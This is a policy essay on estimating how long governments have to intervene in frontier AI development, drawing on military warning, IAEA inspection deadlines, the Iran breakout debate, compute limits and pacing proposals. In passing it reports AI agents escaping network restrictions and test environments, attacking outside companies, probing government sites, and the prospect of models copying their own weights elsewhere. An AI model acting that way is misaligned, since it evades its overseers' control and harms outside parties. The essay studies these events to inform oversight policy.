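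A government may have only hours to prepare by the time its leaders are convinced an attack is coming, as Israel did in 1973. In May of that year, Israel had partly mobilized against an attack that did not come. Early on October 6, its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and they spent part of the morning disagreeing about how many reservists to call up. The attack began at about 2 pm, before most reservists had reached their units.

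Leaders who wait for confirmation may have good reasons. Calling up reservists is expensive and takes people away from their jobs, and the other side may see it as a threat and attack sooner. Each false alarm also makes the next warning less believable. If most warnings are false, waiting is usually the right choice, but it is disastrous when a warning turns out to be true.

Grabo's handbook covers how to get warnings across to policymakers, and Proctor's monograph on warning (2024) treats the need to persuade them as a separate topic. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to classing every warning simply as a success or a failure. This matters for timing because analysts can do their part early and well, and the government as a whole can still act too late.

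Estimates of response time should therefore include decision time. Time passes whether or not officials believe a warning sign, so the estimate should count the days they spend seeking a second opinion, arguing about the downsides of acting or waiting for a minister to return. Past decisions and realistic exercises are better evidence of decision time than a written procedure, which usually shows only how long the steps take when nobody objects. The past decisions also have to be comparable, and officials will rarely have the head start that US officials had on June 12, 2026.

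### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have the most exact version of this calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, checks that countries with civilian nuclear programs are not diverting material to weapons. It cannot watch everything constantly, so it decides how often to inspect based on how fast a country could turn diverted material into bomb parts.

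Inspectors start with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. In the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, this is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, it is enough to contain 25 kg of that isotope. The figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, which needs further processing before anyone could use it in a bomb.

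Conversion time is the time a country would need to turn the material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the country has already built the necessary factories, tested the process with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. It leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. These choices all shorten the estimate, so inspectors plan for a country that is waiting only for the material.

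The third number is the timeliness detection goal, which is how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity has gone missing. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives these goals for countries where the agency has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
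| Their pure compounds, or unused fuel containing them | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors may accept longer detection times where the agency has reached that conclusion and maintained it. The 2022 glossary no longer lists the goals, and the agency now designs inspections for each country after analyzing how that country could get weapons material. The monthly figure is still in use; inspectors should normally verify material like Iran's highly enriched uranium every month, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

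Monthly visits do not guarantee detection within a month, because inspectors sample and measure imperfectly. The 2001 glossary defines a "high" chance of detecting missing material as 90% and a "low" one as 20%, with the chance of a false alarm usually set at 5% or less. If each monthly check independently had a 20% chance of finding a loss, it would take four checks for detection to become more likely than not, compared with one check at 90%.

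In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the nuclear specialist Thomas Cochran (2005) found the goals both too long and too short. A one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days it takes to convert the metal into weapon parts, so a country that removed the metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. The short conversion time is realistic, since Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He adds that limited funding and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals.

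But Cochran also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy. It would not even give agency staff time to write a report for the IAEA's governing board and the board time to report to the UN Security Council, let alone give the council time to put pressure on anyone. The agency's technical advisers had proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The goals are based on how long the metalworking takes and include no extra time for governments to act, so an inspection system could meet all of them and still give a warning too late for anyone to use.

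### Why the Iran deal aimed for a year

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to address this by lengthening breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it rushed. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the deal would extend it from two or three months to at least a year, and keep it there for at least ten years, according to JTA's *Moniz* (2015).

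FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) describes the calculation as the time to make about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium with the centrifuges Iran has. Centrifuges are the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In simplified form:

breakout time ≈ enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges do in a year

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium takes about 5,000 units, according to the physicist Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes. An IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, does a little less than one unit a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them and keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Iran would have needed somewhat more than a year starting from natural uranium, and roughly a year starting from the stockpile.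 Before the deal, Iran had more centrifuges and far more partly enriched uranium, so it had less work left to do and could do it faster.

The arithmetic does not explain why a year was the right target. In *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, Simon Chin and Valerie Lincy (2015) looked for the origin of the figure. The first prominent mention they found was a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left the Obama administration. Samore said that a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility" and that the White House would settle for a year. By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a minimum of a year the standard for the talks, without mentioning force. The assumption was that a year would be enough to detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, take military action.

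The one-year figure seems to have started as a bargaining position that sounded like enough time, and others then treated it as evidence. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* reasoned circularly that a year seemed to be enough because the United States was comfortable with it.

While the talks with Iran were still going on, three former officials estimated how long a response to cheating would take: Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, Olli Heinonen, who had run the IAEA's inspections, and Ray Takeyh, formerly of the State Department. *The Iran Time Bomb*, their Washington Post article, now available from Derasat, describes three stages. US intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would check the report of cheating, and then the IAEA would negotiate with Iran for access to the site. Each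 of these stages could take months, and the Security Council would need at least a few more to agree on a response. If each stage took three months, new sanctions would begin in month ten, leaving about three months for them to change Iran's mind.

The three also doubted that Iran would ever make an obvious dash for a bomb. They expected a series of small violations, none serious enough to justify a crisis. Breakout time is a poor guide in that case because it runs from a clear starting point, and governments would spend their time arguing about whether the dash had begun.

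Whether a year was enough depended on how the government planned to respond. Samore was thinking of bombing a facility, for which a year is ample. Chin and Lincy, citing the physicist Robert Goldston, concluded that sanctions could not work within a year and that the one-year limit therefore relied on the threat of force. Hayden and his co-authors pointed out that the United States had never used force in response to an arms-control violation. If they were right that it would not do so here either, even detecting a breakout on the first day would not have stopped it.

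Later events partly support the critics. The deal is now defunct, and by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which AP calls a short technical step from weapons grade. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, so governments were willing to use force after all. But diplomacy was as slow as the critics had feared. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, about 15 months after inspectors lost access to the main sites. War delayed the process, so this is a weak guide to how long a referral takes in peacetime, but 15 months is longer than the year the deal was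 meant to provide.

The bombing also weakened inspectors' ability to give warning. Before June 2025 they were at Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not locate material they are supposed to check every month. A government that acts on information from the party it is watching may get less information afterward, and an estimate of warning time based on the old level of access will then be too optimistic.

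### Matching the methods to the AI estimate

Software is easier to copy and move than a brigade or a stock of uranium, which weakens all of these comparisons. The methods can still show which figures are needed to estimate warning time for AI.

| Method | Quantity it helps estimate for AI | What to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Backward planning | Response time and notice period | The critical path from the last useful moment back to the first assessment |
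| Readiness categories | Response time | Days until testers, lawyers and computing are ready to start after an alert |
| Assumed warning time | Available time | How long officials are assuming they have, and which events would cancel the assumption |
| Indicator lists | Available time and detection delay | The steps a developer must take before training or release, and how early each one shows |
| Betts's cases of surprise | Response time and margin | Days that officials spend doubting the warning or disagreeing about it |
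| Significant quantity and conversion time | Available time | How much capability matters, and how fast a well-prepared actor could go from the first sign to harm |
| Detection timeliness goals | Detection delay | How often to check, and the chance that one check misses the problem |
| Breakout time | Available time, compared with response time | Whether the time allowed covers the whole response or only detection |

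## Choosing the intervention and its last useful moment

Planning backward requires a date to start from. A commander sets that date for a brigade, but for an AI model it depends on how the government wants to intervene. The first step of the estimate is therefore to choose an intervention and find its last useful moment.

### Six interventions compared

| Intervention | Last useful moment | Can the government reverse it? | What it loses by acting late |
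|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a training run | Just before the run starts | Yes, the run can start later | Saved copies of a partly trained model exist |
| Pause a run under way | Before the model gains the dangerous skill | Yes, the developer can resume from a saved copy | A dangerous model exists and someone has to guard it |
| Limit internal use | Before the model starts the risky work | Yes, staff can get their access back | Damage the model has done, including to its successor |
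| Delay a closed release | Before the first outside users get access | Yes, the release can go ahead later | Harm by early users, until officials have the model withdrawn |
| Withdraw a deployed closed model | No single moment, but the benefit shrinks daily | Yes, the developer can restore access | Harm users have done and skills rivals have copied |
| Block an open-weight release | Just before the upload | Yes, the developer can upload later | Any chance of recalling the model |

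When officials are unsure about a model, they have a reason to act early, because a government can reverse any of these steps but often can't undo the consequences of acting too late. Early action still has drawbacks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay its revenue and leave it behind competitors.

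Preventing a training run is the only intervention that keeps the model from existing. A developer can delay a run for a while. According to its filing, Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic presented this as its own decision, whereas officials would have to persuade or compel a company.

The deadline for pausing training is harder to find because nobody knows in advance when a dangerous skill will appear. Stopping can be quick. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got around its network restrictions during a training exercise and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An automatic safety switch failed, so staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.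 OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

An order naming only one run could have missed the same weakness in the others. The order would also have to specify which stages of training it covers. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had paused only some of its reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

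Limits on internal use are easy to lift, but they can easily come too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model for long-running tasks after limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. But a model may do damage during testing, before staff start using it. Anthropic's filing describes four models that got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. If officials are worried about that kind of accident, they need to act before testing starts, well before any release.

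The deadline for intervening in a closed release is less strict, because officials who miss it can still have the model withdrawn. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it had not yet balanced the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

Withdrawing a model stops new harm, but rivals keep whatever skills they have already copied from it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of its skill with much less computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says Chinese companies do this with American models.

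Officials who miss one deadline can often fall back on a later intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they learn on day 0 that a training run will last from day 30 to day 120, and they need 60 days to respond. They cannot prevent the run, but they can pause it on day 60. If the dangerous skill would have appeared on day 100, the pause prevents it. If it appeared on day 50, the developer already has saved copies with that skill, and officials must get those copies secured and limit their use. Officials have no such fallback after an open-weight release, so the deadline for stopping one deserves the largest margin.

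### Weights are easy to copy and hard to destroy

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so an inventory check would find nothing wrong. Copying is also quick. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer that much in a little over two hours.

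Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. During training, developers normally run many instances of a model's weights on different chips and save copies along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone with access to the hardware might recover the weights from signals the hardware gives off, and this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. A company that deleted every copy could therefore still be unable to prove it to a foreign government.

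A government that plans to intervene before a model's public release could also act too late, because the weights may already have been stolen. IFP judges that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state hackers from taking weights. Barnett would start monitoring a developer as soon as it had a dangerous model, but accepts that the weights might have leaked before monitoring began.

A thief would need little hardware to run a stolen frontier model. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A few chips can run only a few copies, so a small cluster is most worrying when one copy is enough, as it might be for someone who wants help with a weapon.

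When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it found out. IFP warns that models may soon be able to copy their weights to rented servers elsewhere. Barnett cites a RAND study of what governments might try if that happened, including electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, and doubts that even this would be enough.

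### Chips are more like conventional forces

Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and they are still concentrated in a few places. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and a small number of factories make virtually all high-end chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for specialized memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

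The need for electricity further slows a build-up of computing power. IFP reports that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, and that new US transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A government may therefore see a rival's computing power grow over years.

The comparison is weaker for chips that have already left the factory. Smugglers move some of them without records, and the number in smaller countries is rising fast. Barnett points out that even if officials could track most of the world's chips, the rest might be enough for a large training run. Developers can also rent chips in another country. IFP says the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Thailand. An official who counted only the chips inside China would have missed them.

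### Barnett's case for restraining training

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments that later decide to restrict AI development will still be able to. In the system Barnett has in mind, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let other countries check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

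The system is meant to keep "catastrophically dangerous" models from existing. These are models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to prevent such models from existing and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
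|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Developers or states defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including letting models run longer | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
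| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Everything in the "almost impossible" column is software or knowledge, while the hardware problems are all in easier columns. The ratings are judgments, and a "reversible" problem could still take too long to fix. Barnett rates states' refusal of inspections as reversible, citing the US-Soviet arms treaties as a precedent. But those treaties came after decades of rivalry, and a government with a few months of warning could not wait that long.

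Barnett prefers restricting training largely because governments would have fewer places to monitor. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. A model able to do AI research could also find better algorithms without another large training run. Stopping earlier is also politically easier because nobody loses a product they already use.

This depends on a clear difference between training a model and running it. But developers can now make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, so governments might eventually need to monitor large clusters that only run models.

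The larger difficulty is that officials would have to act on forecasts. Barnett accepts that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it, or how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. Planners need a more specific date to work back from, and the nearest usable one is the start of the next training run large enough to worry about.

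### How long a compute limit lasts

A limit on training works only while dangerous models need more computing than it allows. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, reduces that amount every year. Barnett cites estimates that developers need between 3 and 60 times less computing each year to reach the same capability. The effect compounds:

computing needed after *t* years = computing needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^*t*

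Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2025 proposal for notifying governments of frontier runs. A model that needs exactly that much computation today is being trained on 50,000 chips.

| Yearly factor | Computing needed after two years | Chips for the same run after two years | Time until a model that needs ten times the limit today fits under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 5,600 | 25 months |
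| 10 | 10^24 | 500 | 12 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 14 | 7 months |

To keep blocking the same model after two years, regulators would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level at the slow rate, or to a hundredth at the tenfold-a-year rate. Each cut affects more developers, most of them doing harmless work, and a 500-chip site is much harder to notice than a 50,000-chip one.

The two ends of Barnett's range come from different periods and methods. The estimate of about 3 covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It tracks how quickly the least computing used to reach each level of capability has fallen. The 60 depends on subjective weights for the levels, and the median is 16. The author's forecast for the following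 year was about 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Other estimates fall mostly in the lower half of the range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, from values between 2 and 400, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6. Ten is a reasonable planning figure, but a limit that would last a year at that rate could fail in seven months if the true rate is 50.

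Progress might be slower for someone training in secret on a small cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain to a few innovations that help more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, as reported by Epoch AI, switching from an older design to the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and 26 in runs 30 times larger. These experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so the pattern may not hold for real models. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year, but this figure holds data and model size fixed, so it excludes improvements in data.

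Some of the gain also comes from training on the output of stronger models. If a government halted the strongest models, developers of weaker ones would have less of this output to train on, and the limit might last longer than it would at past rates.

A developer could also try to avoid detection by dividing a training run among many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates that clusters too small to require reporting could together exceed the legal thresholds, though at higher cost. The largest published run of this kind is still far smaller. Governments could require smaller clusters to register, but Barnett notes that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

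A compute limit therefore needs regular revision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than before. It notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. But regulators cannot keep lowering the limit forever, and Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also require some restrictions on AI research.

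### Four ways to slow development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" increasingly automated AI development. The following month, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper describes four options for making US companies pace development and argues that the government could already use the simplest one with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time".

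| Option | What companies would have to do | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their models, for example by using all their computing to serve outside customers | Almost none, if penalties are harsh and employees can safely report violations |
| Shares of computing | Spend at least, say, 70% on outside customers and 25% on published safety research | Auditors inside companies, rules on what to publish, and tests of unreleased models |
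| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago to help with AI research | Auditors who can tell when a model is helping with AI research |
| Cap on risk | Stay below a set level of estimated risk | Several competent outside assessors, and a method for putting numbers on the risk |

The group sees the pause as a stopgap. Companies could use it to stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The government would then move to one of the middle two options, and eventually to the cap on risk if it could administer one well.

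Rules that divide a company's computing among different activities need a way to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish nearly all of the research they count as safety work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then be funding research that benefits its competitors. Because the publishing rules would need testing, the group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it later. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems, because otherwise serving customers could become another way to improve their models.

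The nine-month rule would slow companies most when AI was improving fastest, because nine-month-old models would then be furthest behind the newest ones. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

The cap on risk is the best option in theory but the hardest to prepare. It would let companies with good safeguards continue and stop those without them, but companies would press the assessors for low risk scores, and a government could use the scores to punish companies it disliked. The group's example of a cap amounts to roughly a 1% chance per company per month of AI irreversibly taking over, which the group calls enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

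AI Futures Project wants companies and the government to run trials now and choose auditors in advance, so that the harder options take less time to set up. Its authors agree that strict limits should begin by roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now.

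The group estimates that if the United States paused alone, China would catch up in about a year, which limits how long such a pause could last. That is longer than the current American lead because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. An agreement with China could last for years, but a large stock of computing power might build up in the meantime, and AI could then advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed.

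### Pacing only if a threshold is crossed

IFP defines pacing more narrowly. The government and companies would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing to other work, such as selling existing AI more widely, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did part of this voluntarily in August, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

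IFP does not think automated research justifies such a step yet. Even under its version of pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP gives a few examples of possible thresholds, such as a model that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system.

With thresholds agreed in advance, officials would not have to debate what to do in a crisis, but they would still need time to establish that a company had crossed one.

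### Where the three disagree

The three disagree less about setup time than they seem to. IFP also thinks the US government may be able to enforce limits on American companies today, without new technology, by threatening legal action. Barnett is considering a lasting restraint that rival countries can verify, which is harder. All three expect an international pause without preparation to be crude. AI Futures Project thinks countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips, IFP mentions large-scale inspections or closing data centers, and Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states check. IFP fears that without better verification, "pacing" could end up meaning a pause.

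Barnett and AI Futures Project disagree more seriously about whether a dangerous model should exist at all. Barnett would prevent a model that could automate AI research from being created, so the last useful moment to intervene comes before training. AI Futures Project would accept such models under supervision, partly because they could help with safety research, and its nine-month rule applies only when a company starts using them. If a training run began in January and the model was ready for research in June, Barnett's deadline would be five months earlier than AI Futures Project's.

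The evidence on theft favors the earlier deadline. IFP and AI Futures Project both say that American companies cannot yet protect their weights from a determined state, so a model supervised inside the company could still be stolen. Waiting would be safer if security improved.

It is less clear whether officials could rely on thresholds to decide when to act. Barnett doubts that current tests measure dangerous abilities well enough, and IFP has not proposed actual thresholds. OpenAI's experience on September 20 is limited evidence for caution. The company had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and learned otherwise only when the agent did. A threshold that depends on a developer's own controls therefore needs some margin in case those controls fail.

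The pauses of 2026 support the claim that stopping is quick, at least for a company that wants to stop. OpenAI's September halt was its second in three months, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Neither the two halts nor the June interventions show how long it would take to stop a company that resisted. AI Futures Project's estimate of "little setup time" also assumes that the government has already decided to act. The week OpenAI paused, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

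## Measuring the time that training and release allow

The available time ends at the last moment when intervention would still be useful, so the second step of the estimate is to find when it begins. Both dates usually come from the developer's calendar, but companies publish only parts of it, so officials have to piece together the rest from release dates, company statements and a few outside reviews.

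### The developer's calendar

Hardware is the slowest part. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years. A government prepared to block a data center could have most of that time to act, but the data center may be running long before anyone plans the model that worries officials.

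Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and a developer may have several under way at once. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August–September and a third in September–October. If each run took three months, they almost certainly overlapped. The length of post-training is harder to define because a developer can do more of it on a finished model at any time.

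Staff then use the model before outsiders do. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced it for selected partners 42 days later, on April 7. According to The Indian Express, the model that finished training in July was still unreleased in early November, at least three months later. Anthropic chose to wait that long, and a company in more of a hurry might release sooner.

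Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or roughly one every 16 days, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). If Google had given 30 days' notice of each, officials would usually have had about two reviews open at once. Anthropic updated its main public model less often. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days after Fable 5, according to figures from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

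| Stage | Recent figure | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Building chip factories and data centers | Years | Renting or reusing existing ones |
| A large training run | 3 months or more | More efficient training, or upgrading an existing model |
| First internal use to partner access | 42 days for Mythos Preview | The developer's choice |
| End of training to public release | More than 3 months for Anthropic's July model | The developer's choice |
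| One release to the next | About 16 days at Google, 84 days for Fable | Releasing upgrades separately |

A new release is not always much more capable than the last. In the spring of 2024, three models in a row set records on Epoch AI's index of general capability. They came 34 to 40 days apart, and each raised the record by only a little over one point. By comparison, about eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. If officials fully reviewed every release, they would spend much of their time on models that could do little more than the previous one.

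### Why a long run may give little warning

Suppose pre-training lasts 90 days, post-training lasts 30, and staff then use the model for 42 days before partners get it. Only the first two figures are invented. How much of this time officials can use depends on what evidence they need before they will act.

| Officials start responding at | Days left before internal use | Days left before partner access |
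|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training | 120 | 162 |
| End of pre-training | 30 | 72 |
| First tests of the finished model, day 120 | 0 | 42 |
| A second round of tests, day 134 | Too late | 28 |

Officials who need 60 days to respond will miss both deadlines if they wait for the first tests, even though they could have known about the run for four months.

Using the earlier days means relying on forecasts, and recent ones have been poor. Britain's AI Security Institute measures cyber capability by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterward, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber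 capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). For an official worried about models that can handle tasks four times as long as today's, which is two doublings away, the November estimate gives 16 months of warning and the February estimate gives a little over nine.

Developers can test the copies they save during a run, but these tests can also miss skills. A copy saved before post-training lacks any skills that post-training will add. Even a finished model may fail its first few attempts at a task it can sometimes complete. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks, on an industrial control system, in three out of ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so a tester who tried only three times could easily conclude that it lacked the skill.

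Test results also depend on how much computing testers allow. The security firm Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex a limit of two million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model could solve half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it could solve half of those that take 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At Lyptus's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain would normally take about ten months. A government that tested with the lower limit could therefore believe that a capability was ten months away when the model already had it.

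Some tests are now too easy for the most capable models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's limited set, so the results give only a lower bound on their abilities. Testers need time to write harder tasks before they can measure how much more the models can do.

### Upgrades without a new run

A developer can also make an existing model more dangerous without starting another large run. Chan and colleagues mention that developers might avoid the delay of long runs by repeatedly post-training one model. Suppose a developer reports a training run that ends in March, and the government tests the model and finds nothing alarming. In May the developer spends three weeks on post-training that happens to make the model much better at breaking into networks. The time available to intervene is now those three weeks plus however long staff wait before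 using the upgraded version, and officials may believe they have already dealt with this model.

An upgrade can happen without any training. The security company Semgrep tested how well several models found a common type of software flaw. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison said the biggest differences were between a model with a simple prompt and one inside a "decent harness", meaning software that picks out the relevant code and directs the model to it. Outsiders can build such software after release, so testing an open-weight model before it is uploaded may underestimate what users will eventually get out of it.

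The time a government has to intervene in an upgrade therefore depends mostly on the gap between the developer's first tests of the upgrade and its first use. A government that planned around the start of large training runs would often have no date to count from.

### How far behind other developers are

Delaying one model has less effect once another developer offers the same capability. Researchers usually estimate how long that takes by checking when a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight models.

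Raschka scores models on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, so that old and new models are comparable. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between its release and that of the earliest publicly available closed model with at least the same score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1. Raschka's estimate of about three months is based on the 93 days that had passed since Fable 5.1's release by December 3, 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The 93-day figure grows by one every day until a better open-weight model appears. The 64-day figure is more useful to a government that wants to know how long after a closed release an equivalent open model might arrive, although the gap was longer for other models, at 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

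Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated it at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put it at six to seven months. In July, the AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On the institute's short, separate tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released about four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the lag was about seven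 months. The institute gives the seven-month result less weight because it comes from fewer tests and because the open models might have failed at planning over a long attack rather than at hacking.

An index that averages many kinds of test can hide this sort of weakness. Models may also do better on tests their developers have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A lag measured on rented servers may also understate the lag for an attacker with ordinary equipment. Mozilla suggests running Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips, and open models that fit on a single server score well below the best open models.

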